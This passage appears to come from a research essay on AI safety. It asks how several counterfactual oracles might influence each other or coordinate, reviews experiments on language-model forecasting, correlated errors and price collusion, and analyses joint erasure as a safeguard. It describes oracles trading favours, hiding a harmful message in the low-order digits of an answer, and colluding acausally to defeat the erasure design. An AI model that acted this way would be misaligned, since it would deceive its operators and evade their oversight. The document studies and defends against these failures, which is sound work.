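In the same example, oracle 1 acts on wrong beliefs, which is the first drawback Armstrong acknowledged. A capable oracle 2 would predict oracle 1's answer of 174.0 and respond with 186.1, not the 149.5 that oracle 1 assumed. Oracle 1's best answer would then have been 192.1. Armstrong saw this inaccuracy as the tradeoff for rejecting all deals and forcing others to adjust.

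Adversaries are a more serious difficulty. If oracle 2 really would give the cooperative answer whatever happened, oracle 1's last, causal step would lead it to cooperate as well. Oracle 2 therefore gains by pretending that its answer is inevitable. Oracle 1 has to notice that a partner facing an honest oracle would have no interest in carrying this out. It also has to check whether an ancestor of oracle 2 built it to be unable to give any other answer. If so, oracle 1 must work out how the ancestor would have responded to the default. Under the rule, the oracle simply ignores any offer or threat, but it still has to recognise one.

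The rule would also be unstable. An agent that followed it would defect against its own copy and get $1,000, whereas cooperative twins get $1 million, so it would have a reason to design a successor that follows a different rule. Armstrong warned that the operators would have to keep checking that optimisation, whether inside the oracle or in its training, hadn't removed the rule.

The last problem is that an oracle may not know which copy it is. Even a causal reasoner starts to behave like a functional one if it asks what policy would be best for all its copies, given that it could be any of them. Armstrong proposed specifying the oracle's position in advance: it is the oracle in this box, at this time, and if it isn't, it should behave as if it were. In the comments, Ofer asked how anyone could specify this for a model produced by supervised learning, since a distant superintelligence could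 have simulated all of its inputs. Someone suggested giving simulated worlds a prior probability of zero. Ofer replied that this assumes control over the model's prior before training, and that adding instructions to the question wouldn't help, because the simulations could contain the same instructions.

Armstrong judged a group of counterfactual oracles safe if all of them reason causally, if some do and the rest follow his rule, or if all but one follow it. He considered groups of functional oracles potentially dangerous, along with mixtures of functional and causal ones. These safety conditions are hard for an operator to meet because they depend on the inner workings of oracles that other people have built.

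### What a trained predictor would have to be like

All these arguments assume an oracle that aims for a high score, but training might not produce one. Coordination requires much more than mutual influence, which needs only accurate predictions and so applies to any competent predictor.

An oracle that picks an equilibrium on purpose has to compare possible answers by the scores they would lead to. It must also represent the other oracles in enough detail to predict them, and treat their answers as depending on its own. An oracle that estimates a probability and reports it has no reason to compare answers by score, and Hudson and Treutlein's argument that estimating and reporting is simpler to learn applies here too.

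*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* asks whether the agent can find and check a correspondence between two algorithms, and gives up on defining when they are the same. Two copies of one model on different machines are an easy case. Two systems with different code may still correspond in the one respect that matters, just as two different makes of thermostat both switch the heating on below the set temperature. The agent weighs any correspondence it could benefit from by the probability that it is real, and falls back on causal reasoning if it finds none.

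In the made-up game, let p be the probability that oracle 2's choice will match oracle 1's, and assume oracle 2 is otherwise honest. Cooperating is then worth 0.99 × p, compared with 0.90 if both are honest, so oracle 1 would have to be about 91% sure of the match for cooperating to be the better choice. That confidence might be reasonable for copies of the same model, but it would need a lot of justification for systems from two companies that keep their methods secret.

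An oracle that cares only about the current question might still coordinate. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein describe a myopic oracle that gives a somewhat worse answer now because doing so is evidence that its past and future answers are also chosen to help, and it expects that help to outweigh the loss. They consider this especially likely if the oracle predicts that people will ask it more questions before the current one is settled. The oracle's other answers then play the same role as another company's oracle.

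Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal reasoners by default, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the model predicts. But a capable acausal reasoner would behave exactly like a causal one on those examples, so we can't use the data to tell them apart.

When the erased episodes come from a world containing other oracles, favours are easier to detect from the data than equilibria. If an oracle answered 196.1 as a favour, the price in its erased episodes would average 197.1. Training on its own error would push its answer towards 197.1, which is one reason to doubt that training would often lead to coordinated error. The bank's panic produces no such error, because both forecasts of 98.11% match the erased episodes perfectly, whether the oracles reached them by a shared calculation or because of an old fault.

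## Has interaction among predictors been observed?

There seems to be no published experiment with two or more counterfactual oracles. Armstrong and O'Rorke simulated a single one, and adding a second network to their simulation of 26 companies would mostly confirm hand arithmetic. A live test would be more informative, but slow. With two oracles and independent erasures at 1%, 10,000 questions would give each oracle about 100 scored answers, but both answers would be hidden only about once, giving the experimenters a single observation of the world without forecasts.

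The evidence covers separate steps of the argument and comes mostly from experiments with large language models, which learn from huge collections of past text, and with pricing programs that aim for profit. None of these experiments involves erasure, so at best they show whether predictors influence or resemble each other, not what happens when operators hide one answer and people still read another.

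### Forecasts copied from other forecasters

Language models rely heavily on existing forecasts when given them. The clearest measurements come from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems and people forecast real events. Half of its questions come from platforms such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and Metaculus, where they submit probabilities. These questions already have public forecasts, which many of the models receive in their prompts. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that several models copied these forecasts. The answers of GPT-4.5, the most accurate model on the benchmark at the time, had a correlation of 0.994 with the forecasts in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the same number.

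A model could also end up close to the market by reasoning well from the same facts. ForecastBench allows a check because it runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market forecast in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum author, compares 2,916 such pairs. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The median score was 51.5 without the market forecast and 68.1 with it. Submitting the market forecast unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models got nearly all of their accuracy from that forecast and lost a little by adjusting it.

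These models had no access to news, which probably exaggerates their dependence. The more elaborate system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also benefited from the market price but improved on it. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.075, against 0.096 for the price alone.

These results make it plausible that a second oracle with access to a hidden forecast would republish it, although the models in the experiments copied forecasts that were already public. Preventing this would take some care, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts can reach a model through its training data or web searches as well as its prompt.

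AI forecasts can also enter the public forecasts that other models copy. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes AI agents that trade on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. On Kalshi, they can search the web for other people's forecasts before trading. Their trades can move prices that later appear in another model's prompt. The strength of this loop depends on how much of the trading AI agents do, which nobody seems to have measured. The Metaculus tournament results collected in *AI forecasting in 2026* compare the accuracy of bots and professional forecasters, but don't show whether the bots use each other's forecasts.

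An oracle may also need to infer a forecast it can't see. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested something similar with groups of three AI traders. Each trader received private clues about a yes-or-no question, and the three traders' clues together determined the answer. Traders could learn about each other's clues by watching the price move. Across 1,772 markets, the median final price implied a 91% probability for the correct answer. The median was close to 100% in the two easier kinds of puzzle, 73% in a harder one and 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. Newer models tested in April 2026 did better on all but the hardest puzzles, which required more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

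Two steps would be enough to do damage in the chip market, where two rounds of replies take an oracle about three quarters of the way from the baseline to the equilibrium. But Galanis's traders were inferring facts that the experimenter had fixed in advance. No forecast could change the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well models would reason about a forecast that does.

### Shared mistakes

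Some of the arguments about coordination assumed that the oracles were alike. Language models from different companies do resemble each other, even in their errors.

The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, looking only at questions both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same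 answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Researchers had noticed earlier that different models can make the same mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

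The evidence on forecasts themselves is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters each toss a separate coin to choose between 40% and 60%, and half of the events happen, independently of the coins. The forecasts are independent, but the errors have a correlation of 0.96. We therefore can't infer from Spiro's figure how far the models share misconceptions. The multiple-choice studies avoid this problem because they count only matching wrong answers.

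*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) removes a different shared cause, the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. Seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios, and the analysis subtracted the part of each model's behaviour that this gap could explain. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, though there were only 21 pairs of models to compare.

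None of this is evidence of influence, because the models answered separately and similar training could explain the resemblance. Two counterfactual oracles with identical blind spots could still both forecast a world in which nobody reads an answer, as long as people really don't read one. Shared errors mainly make disagreement less useful as a warning. An operator who asks two oracles about the bank and gets 98.11% from both might take this as confirmation, but both forecasts could come from the same mistake or the same panic.

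The results also give some support to the assumption that one oracle's choice is evidence about another's. In the made-up exchange of favours, an oracle needed to be about 91% sure that its partner would make the same choice before cooperating was worthwhile. The 60% and 87% rates of matching wrong answers aren't estimates of that probability, because they come from questions about law, science and similar subjects. Two models can share a misconception about Colombian law without reasoning alike about whether to help each other.

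### Matching answers and high prices

Models can sometimes choose the same answer without exchanging messages. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models, partly on 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the version of the instructions, players had to pick any answer they liked, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same answer as the partner.

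The models matched each other more often than people did when the task was simply to pick an option. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning didn't help the models. One of them, GPT-oss-120B, often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the order. The models' matches seem to come more from shared habit than from strategy.

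Shared habits could still matter at the bank, where theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the oracles reach. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to favour options in the middle. If each of the bank's oracles expected the other to answer in the middle of the scale, at 50%, both would answer 98.11% and cause the panic, even though neither preferred it. The experiment supports the idea that habits like this can select an equilibrium, but its models weren't forecasting anything and weren't scored on accuracy.

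Pricing experiments are closer to the worry about collusion because pricing programs can keep prices high without being told to cooperate. In these experiments, rival sellers usually set prices over many rounds. Each can win customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if prices stay high. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that sellers using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for maximizing long-run reward, could settle on prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found the same when language models set the prices.

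*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust collusion was by varying the sellers. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and didn't know how demand depended on price. Patient sellers were instructed to maximise profit over a long period, and myopic sellers to care about immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
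|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic sellers | about 0% |
| Two sellers, one with less data about past prices | 7% |
| One patient seller and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The result for two myopic sellers is encouraging for counterfactual oracles, whose reward is meant to be episodic. But a prompt made the sellers myopic, and the experiment doesn't test whether training would make an oracle equally myopic. The result for the mixed pair is less reassuring, since one myopic seller only halved the price increase. An operator who builds a properly episodic oracle may still have to deal with someone else's oracle that plans ahead.

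Prices also seem to depend on what the sellers can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Language models kept prices high when they set a new price every round and could read a raw record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices. Other versions received only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices for many rounds at once. When these competed against copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two versions differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the rival's prices.

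Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study of filling stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station. According to Keppo and colleagues, the increase also required every local competitor to adopt the software. This fits coordination between programs better than a general improvement in pricing, which should have helped a lone station as well.

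Pricing programs can sustain high prices by means that counterfactual oracles lack. A seller profits in the same round in which its rival keeps prices high, and can punish undercutting in later rounds. In the exchange Armstrong described, an oracle would benefit only in a round where its own answer was hidden. No pricing experiment has tested whether AI systems would make that kind of exchange.

### From forecast to outcome

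Circular influence also requires readers who react strongly enough to change the outcome, and the evidence for that is indirect. In a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, which Galanis summarises, the researchers randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days. Because the pushes were random, news about the events can't explain it. Traders may have treated the altered prices as information, or too few may have bothered to correct them. Either way, a published forecast can affect later forecasts of the same event for two months, as it did in the weekly updates on chip prices. The experiment doesn't show that the events themselves became more or less likely.

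Spiro looked for a similar effect of AI forecasts on human ones in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the answers that language models give, but this was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for both the forecasts and the models' answers moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro also compared forecasts from early 2023 with answers collected from newer models in 2025, which the forecasters couldn't have read. People may have more reason to follow AI forecasts now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the best AI systems are about as accurate as superforecasters, people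 with exceptional forecasting records.

People who bet on an outcome can also change it directly, to make their own prediction come true rather than in reaction to a forecast. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over periods as short as five minutes, and links them to manipulation of the prices that decide the bets. By March 2026, people were trading about $30 million of the bitcoin contracts a day. Bettors who can move a price in ordinary rounds can also move it in an erased one, which is a reason to be careful about asking oracles to predict such prices.

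The closest evidence of people reacting to a prediction is the box-choosing experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, where participants adapted to an AI's predictions of their own choices. A market forecast has to affect many people at once, and how far two counterfactual oracles differ from the baseline depends heavily on how strongly those people react. None of these studies measures how strongly people react to a forecast of a real market.

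## Does erasing every answer together restore the no-influence property?

Joint erasure uses one random draw to hide the answers of all the oracles concerned. It is meant to leave people with no forecasts to read in the scored rounds, so how strongly they react to forecasts would hardly matter. The idea was already implicit in the 2019 discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, where the commenter who worried about rival stock-market oracles blamed the groups' failure to use the same random number generator.

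### One draw for the whole group

A round runs as it does for a lone oracle, except that once every oracle has recorded its answer, a single random draw that none of them can predict determines whether all the answers are erased. Erasure, E, happens with a small probability ε. In that case, all the answers stay hidden until the outcomes are known, and each oracle is scored on its own answer. Otherwise, the operators give every oracle a reward of zero and shut them all down before releasing any answers.

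Oracle i's reward is Rᵢ = I_E × S(Fᵢ, oᵢ), so its best answer is oᵢ = E[Fᵢ | E]. The formula is the same as for a single oracle, except that E is now the event in which every answer in the group is erased. The expectation no longer includes worlds in which people read another oracle's forecast, so it is the baseline the operators wanted.

With separate draws, no oracle could influence its own score, but each could influence the others' scores. Joint erasure gives the group a stronger form of the no-influence property:

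E[F | E, o₁, …, oₙ] = E[F | E].

No oracle's answer can now affect an outcome used to score any of them. Each oracle has one best answer whatever the others say, so there is only one equilibrium. The chip oracles answer 100 and the bank's oracles answer 10%, even if each expects the other to announce something absurd.

The shared draw also makes leaks between the oracles harmless. If a data feed delivers o₁ to oracle 2 in an erased round, oracle 2 may copy it, but nobody reads the copy before the outcome is known.

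### When the erasures only partly coincide

In practice a company might miss the shared signal or act on it too late. The erasure coupling ρ, the probability that the second oracle's answer is erased given that the first one's is, measures how well the draws coincide. In the chip market, where the price is 100 plus half the average forecast people read, each of two oracles expects a price of 100 with probability ρ and of 100 + 0.5 × o otherwise. Therefore

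o = 100 + 0.5 × (1 − ρ) × o, which gives o = 100 / (1 − 0.5 × (1 − ρ)).

Independent draws are the special case where ρ equals the erasure probability. The table shows the same reasoning for the bank, where a forecast of 50% or more causes a panic, and for the road, which drivers avoid if they read that a jam is more likely than not.

| ρ | Chip price forecast | Forecast in the bank panic | Forecasts of a traffic jam |
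|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 198.0 | 98.1% | 100% and 1% |
| 0.1 | 181.8 | 90.1% | 100% and 10% |
| 0.5 | 133.3 | 54.5% | 100% and 50% |
| 0.6 | 125.0 | no panic | 60% from both |
| 0.9 | 105.3 | no panic | 90% from both |
| 1 | 100 | no panic | 100% from both |

As ρ rises, the bias in the chip forecast shrinks steadily, but the panic disappears at a threshold. If oracle 2 gives a panic forecast, oracle 1's best reply is 99% minus ρ times 89 percentage points. Once ρ exceeds about 0.55, this reply is below 50%, which is too low to cause a panic, and oracle 2's best reply to it is 10%. With independent draws, more than 55% of all answers would have to be hidden to prevent the panic, but with a shared draw, hiding 1% can be enough.

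Much weaker coupling, anything above about 0.10, is enough to make the oracles score worse in the panic than in the calm, because they can no longer be so sure of a run. The panic could still start by accident and persist, but at ρ = 0.5 it would be easy to notice, because both oracles would forecast a 54.5% chance of a run while the bank suffered one in 99% of ordinary rounds.

In the road example, a coupling ρ above 0.5 ends the contradictory forecasts but leaves some bias. At ρ = 0.6, both oracles forecast a 60% chance of a jam, although a jam is certain if nobody reads a forecast.

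When only one company makes mistakes, the other company's oracle gives the biased forecast. Suppose oracle 1's operators always act on the shared signal, but oracle 2's operators miss it one time in ten. Oracle 1's answer is hidden whenever oracle 2's is, so oracle 2 answers 100. But when oracle 1's answer is hidden, people still read oracle 2's forecast a tenth of the time, so oracle 1 answers 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105. Oracle 1's operators can correct this by scoring an answer only after confirming that the other company also hid its own. They lose a tenth of their training examples, but oracle 1's forecast returns to 100.

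Larger groups need more reliable coupling, because people can still read a forecast if even one survives. If every company independently misses the signal one time in ten, the answer is 105 with two oracles, 110.5 with three and 144 with ten.

### Why the exchange of favours stops

The exchange Armstrong described depended on rounds in which people read one oracle's answer while the other oracle was scored. With a shared draw, people read nothing in 1% of rounds and both oracles are scored, while in the rest people read both answers and neither oracle is scored. A harmful answer could still lead people to build a hostile system in a round where they read it, but that round would have no score for the system to improve.

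With the made-up payoffs, an honest answer now scores 0.9 and a harmful one scores 0, whatever the other oracle does. A causal oracle has no reason to cooperate, and neither does an evidential or functional oracle that expects its partner to match its choice. This holds even if the partner has committed to giving the harmful answer. The operators therefore don't need to know how the other oracles in the group reason, which they did need to know under Armstrong's rule for refusing deals.

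The small favour in the chip market disappears too, because people never read the other forecast in a scored round.

Partial coupling weakens the exchange in two stages. Each oracle scores 1 − ρ if both cooperate and 0.9 if both are honest, so they stop gaining from the exchange once ρ exceeds 0.1. But an oracle whose partner cooperates scores only 0.9 × ρ by being honest, which is worse than cooperating until ρ reaches about 0.53. Between these two values, each oracle would score higher if they both stopped cooperating, but neither would gain by stopping alone.

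### The cost in training examples

Operators could also get the baseline forecast by keeping independent draws and scoring an oracle only when erasures happen to hide every answer. The reward for each of two oracles would be I_E₁ × I_E₂ × S(F, o), and the best answer would again be E[F | E₁, E₂]. The companies would have to tell each other when an erasure has happened, but each could keep control of its own draws.

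The drawback is how rarely anyone learns anything. The table assumes a 1% chance of erasure and one question a week.

| Method | Questions per scored answer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draw, any number of oracles | 100 | about 2 years |
| Independent draws, two oracles | 10,000 | about 190 years |
| Independent draws, three oracles | 1,000,000 | about 19,000 years |

To match the shared draw's training rate, two oracles with independent draws would each have to hide 10% of their answers, and three would each have to hide about 22%. With three, at least one forecast would be missing in more than half of all rounds. Even for one oracle, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes training only on erased episodes as potentially expensive and slow, and says it gives up chances to learn useful information.

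In the *Contest* entry where a person answers a question with the oracle's help on smaller ones, the entrant considered rewarding the oracle only if erasures also hid all the smaller answers. This would remove the incentive to manipulate, but rewards would again be very rare. The entrant suggested making erasures more likely with each further subquestion, or increasing the reward steeply with the depth at which the erasure occurred, so that most of the expected reward came from complete erasures.

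The chip market shows how far extra reward can go. Suppose the two oracles have independent 1% draws, and a score counts w times as much if the other answer is hidden too. Each oracle then behaves as if the coupling were

wρ / (wρ + 1 − ρ).

With w = 99 this is 0.5 and the forecast is 133. With w = 10,000 it is about 0.99 and the forecast is 100.5. The reward now favours an answer close to the right one, but an oracle that has to learn from outcomes still sees a complete erasure only once in 10,000 questions. That one outcome counts as much as 10,000 others, so an unusual month could distort its forecasts for a long time.

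Wei Dai raised a different objection to the entrant's proposal. Without help on any of the smaller questions, the person would have to work through the whole tree of questions alone. With ten subquestions per question and three levels of subquestions, the tree would contain over 1,000 questions. The person would run out of time, and the oracle would accurately predict a useless answer. The entrant agreed. Erasing every answer suits questions about what happens without forecasts, but it doesn't work for a design that needs the help of other answers.

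A shared draw has two drawbacks. With independent 1% draws, people are left without any chip forecast once in 10,000 rounds, but with a shared draw it happens once in 100. A shared draw also makes the oracles' errors less independent. If each oracle estimates the price from 25 erased episodes, and each price varies randomly by about 20, its estimate is typically off by 4 because of that variation. If the oracles learned from different episodes, averaging their forecasts would reduce this error to 2.8. With a shared draw, both learn from the same 25 prices and may make the same mistake.

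*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer. Readers would always get their forecast, but there would be no outcomes from real erasures to check it against.

### Several questions under one erasure

A company can use joint erasure without anyone else's cooperation if only its own questions matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke's summed reward for several questions is joint erasure of this kind. Because all the answers are hidden, each one affects only its own term in the sum, so the oracle does best by getting each one right. Separate oracles with a shared draw give the same answers.

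Using one draw for many questions also reduces the share of time people go without forecasts. Suppose 20 companies each ask one question a week about a price 90 days ahead, and an erasure silences all their oracles until the price is known. If every question has its own 1% draw, an erasure comes after about 35 days of use, and the oracles are silent 72% of the time. With one weekly draw for all 20 questions, they are silent about 11% of the time, and every erasure gives all 20 oracles a score.

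The answers don't have to be single numbers. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome x and a probability o, and the scoring rule treats x as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the function g behind the rule is increasing as well as convex, an oracle that states the correct probability o has an expected score of g(o), so it does best by naming the most likely outcome. Suppose three suppliers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the cheapest next year, and g(o) = o². The expected scores for naming them are then 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

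This format heavily rewards predictable outcomes. If another oracle's published answer made the first supplier certain to win, the expected score would rise from 0.25 to 1. Oracles with independent draws could therefore raise each other's expected scores by making outcomes more predictable, but oracles under joint erasure could not.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also let operators start another oracle for further questions as soon as the previous one has shut down. This is quicker than preparing a list in advance, but the answers may be inconsistent with each other. For example, suppose the laptop costs 300 plus the price of two chips. If one erasure covers both questions, the forecasts are 100 for a chip and 500 for a laptop. If people first read the chip forecast of 100, the price of a chip rises to 150, and an oracle asked about laptops afterwards answers 600.

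The laptop forecast is correct for the world in which the operators asked for it, and it can't affect its own score. Its only fault is that it describes a world where people have already read the chip forecast. Whether that makes it less useful depends on the question. A company deciding whether to publish a laptop forecast today wants to know what will happen if it doesn't, given everything people have already read. An economist studying what prices would be without any forecasts needs the figure of 500, which no later draw can supply because people have already read the chip forecast.

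### Assuming that all future answers stay hidden

An early commenter on Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper suggested extending the erasure over time, so that the oracle assumes people will ignore all its future answers as well as its current one. There would then be no need to stop anyone from asking again.

Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting a world in which somebody asks again and again and every answer is erased. If somebody asks ten times, the probability of that world is 10⁻²⁰, the same as at the far end of the ten-link relay. The person asking would probably be very frustrated, and their behaviour in that state would determine all the oracle's answers. Armstrong thought it was better to reduce repeated questions than to permit them.

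The frustration makes the forecast less useful but doesn't give the oracle any influence, because the price it predicts still doesn't depend on anything it says. If buyers who had been refused a forecast ten times hoarded chips and drove the price up to 130, the oracle would answer 130, even if the real market were calm.

The improbability causes two problems. First, operators could never collect training examples from such a world, so the oracle would have to predict it without any. Second, a predictor conditioned on a very unlikely event may attribute it to something other than chance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model asked to predict a world where they do might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken control there. It suggests that people commit in advance to ignoring the output if a true random number generator, such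 as a quantum device, produces a chosen result. Even then, the model might attribute that result to tampering.

How much this matters depends on the number of draws. Suppose, for illustration, that an oracle believes there is a one in a million chance that someone has sabotaged the system so that it hides every answer. After one shared 1% erasure, chance is still 10,000 times as likely an explanation as sabotage. If three independent 1% draws all produce erasures, the two explanations are equally likely. After ten erasures in a row, sabotage is 10¹⁴ times as likely. Armstrong's objection is very damaging to the commenter's proposal but has little force against one shared draw if nobody asks again until the outcome is known.

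A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's work later similarly proposed having oracles answer as if a law of nature prevented anyone from reading an oracle's prediction. People in that world would have no reason to build a replacement, since they couldn't read its answers either. That world would also resemble the real one more closely than a world in which oracles can't exist. But no draw can produce a world with a different law of nature, so this version would also have no training examples.

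### Companies that stay outside the draw

Joint erasure protects the forecast only if the draw covers every oracle whose answers people would otherwise act on. In a model entry for *Contest*, Armstrong specified that if an erasure hid a forecast of Google's share price, the programmers would not repeat the question for a month, "neither to this Oracle nor to any other". The programmers can promise this only for themselves, not for another company.

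Companies could share a draw without revealing their designs by using an unpredictable public random number, published after all the oracles had recorded their answers. Getting companies to obey the draw would be harder. A company gains most from ignoring it when the others obey, because that company then has the only forecast on the market.

One such company can undo the arrangement. Suppose any number of chip oracles share a perfect draw, while an outsider makes its own independent 1% draw. When the members' answers are hidden, people nearly always read the outsider's, and vice versa. The equations are then the same as for two uncoupled oracles, and every oracle answers 198. If the outsider has only a few loyal buyers and nobody switches, the members' forecast stays much closer to 100. The stronger no-influence property still holds among the members, but not for the larger group that includes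 the outsider, so the members' forecast is no longer a baseline.

It is also hard to decide which forecasters belong in the group. Hudson and Treutlein point out that many existing systems make predictions, sometimes self-fulfilling ones, and that people can create an asset bubble without any technical help. Excluding everything that predicts isn't feasible, and any cutoff based on capability will miss some sources of influence. But the draw needs to include only the forecasters whose answers depend on the oracles' usual answers. An analyst who would forecast 120 whatever the oracles answered can be left out, because that forecast is part of the world they are predicting.

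### Oracles that might exist

The commenter who raised the problem of imaginary partners also pointed out that even a draw covering every oracle in the world might not be enough if the oracles don't know it covers them all.

For an oracle that only predicts, the effect is modest. Suppose the chip oracles assign a 10% chance to people reading a forecast from an unknown oracle while theirs are hidden. If their predictions assume the unknown oracle has its own independent 1% draw, they answer 107.7 instead of 100. If the unknown oracle doesn't exist, prices in erased episodes will stay near 100, and training will gradually correct the mistake.

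An exchange of favours with an imaginary partner is more troubling. With the made-up payoffs, a functional oracle that expected any partner to match its choice would give the harmful answer only if it put the chance of a partner existing above 90%. But Armstrong noted that an oracle could put the harmful message in the least significant part of its answer, losing little accuracy. If this raised the harmful answer's score in an undisturbed world from 0 to 0.899, a 1% chance of a partner would be enough.

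In that case no scored outcome depends on any oracle's answer, so the no-influence property holds. But the oracle behaves as if the property didn't hold, and people read the harmful message in ordinary rounds, so this is a safety failure as well as a loss of usefulness. To prevent it, operators would have to give the oracle good evidence that the draw covers every oracle, or limit answers to too few digits to hold a message.

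### What people turn to when every forecast disappears

Hudson and Treutlein expect people to look for another predictor even when a single oracle is missing. Joint erasure gives people more reason to look. With independent draws, a buyer who lost one chip forecast could still read the other, but joint erasure removes both at once.

Suppose buyers turn to an old statistical model that always forecasts 120, and react to it as they would to an oracle. The price in erased rounds is then 160, and so is every oracle's forecast. That is a poor estimate of the price without any forecasts, but there is no circular influence, because the old model would forecast 120 whatever the oracles answered. A forecast of 160 may be more useful than one of 100 to someone who wants to know what buyers would do if the oracles closed down.

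If the substitute has instead been trained on the oracles' published answers, it forecasts roughly what the oracles usually say, and people can read it even when the draw has hidden today's answers. If everyone relies on it, the price in an erased round is 100 + 0.5 × o, where o is the oracles' usual answer, and the only stable forecast is 200. Today's hidden answers still have no effect on today's price, so the property holds within each round. Over many rounds, however, the oracles learn from prices that their own earlier answers helped to set, and hiding all of today's answers together doesn't prevent this.

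## What can be done when the answers cannot all be erased together?

A company that can't make its competitors hide their forecasts can still change which hypothetical world its own oracle predicts, how it trains or scores the oracle, or what kind of answer it asks for. It can also adopt Armstrong's rule for refusing deals on its own, but that rule guards mainly against bargains, and in the chip market it still left the forecast at 174 when the baseline was 100.

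### Imagining a world without other forecasts

A counterfactual oracle's forecast returns to the baseline if nobody in its predicted world reads any other oracle's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein conclude that to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts among several counterfactual oracles, each must make its forecast for a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. Requiring that oracles cannot exist rules out the chain of replacement oracles. In the chip market, every oracle would then answer 100, no matter how many companies had one.

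Such a world is very different from ours. Hudson and Treutlein expect that people in it might still do useful research on AI safety, but would not come up with good policies for delaying advanced AI. Chip prices are also hard to forecast this way. AI companies would presumably buy far fewer chips if nobody could build an oracle, so the forecast might describe a slump caused by lower demand rather than by anything to do with forecasting.

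Someone objected that, under a proposed law of nature against reading oracles' answers, people who got no answer from one oracle would build another that worked. The proposer replied that the law would apply to all oracles, including any new one, which settles the objection.

Neither of these worlds can supply training examples, and Hudson and Treutlein say that nobody currently knows how to train an oracle for a world where oracles can't exist. Because there are no outcomes to contradict the oracle's picture of the imagined world, training may also favour a picture that is easy to predict over one that is accurate. For example, the oracle's picture could include a chip market where prices never move, and its forecasts for that market would always look excellent.

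An oracle can be made to describe an imagined world either by giving it the goal of predicting that world while it knows the real one, or by making it believe the imagined world is real. Hudson and Treutlein think the first is much easier to train, but prefer the second for safety, because an AI system that doesn't realise it can affect the world has no reason to try. Keeping a capable system from realising this would be difficult, since it might work it out from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. A commenter disliked the idea of impairing an AI's understanding at all, and called such designs "unnatural and just begging to be broken".

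### Replacing the oracle with a simple forecaster

Many of these difficulties arise because people try to replace a missing forecast. Hudson and Treutlein therefore suggest that the oracle predict what would happen if people instead read the forecast of a simpler system that always gives the same set of probabilities.

Suppose the stand-in for a chip oracle always forecasts 120. A lone oracle then answers 100 + 0.5 × 120 = 160. With two companies, each imagining a stand-in for its own oracle only, buyers read 120 from one company and the usual answer o from the other. The price is 100 plus half the average of the two, so

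o = 100 + 0.25 × 120 + 0.25 × o, and o ≈ 173.3.

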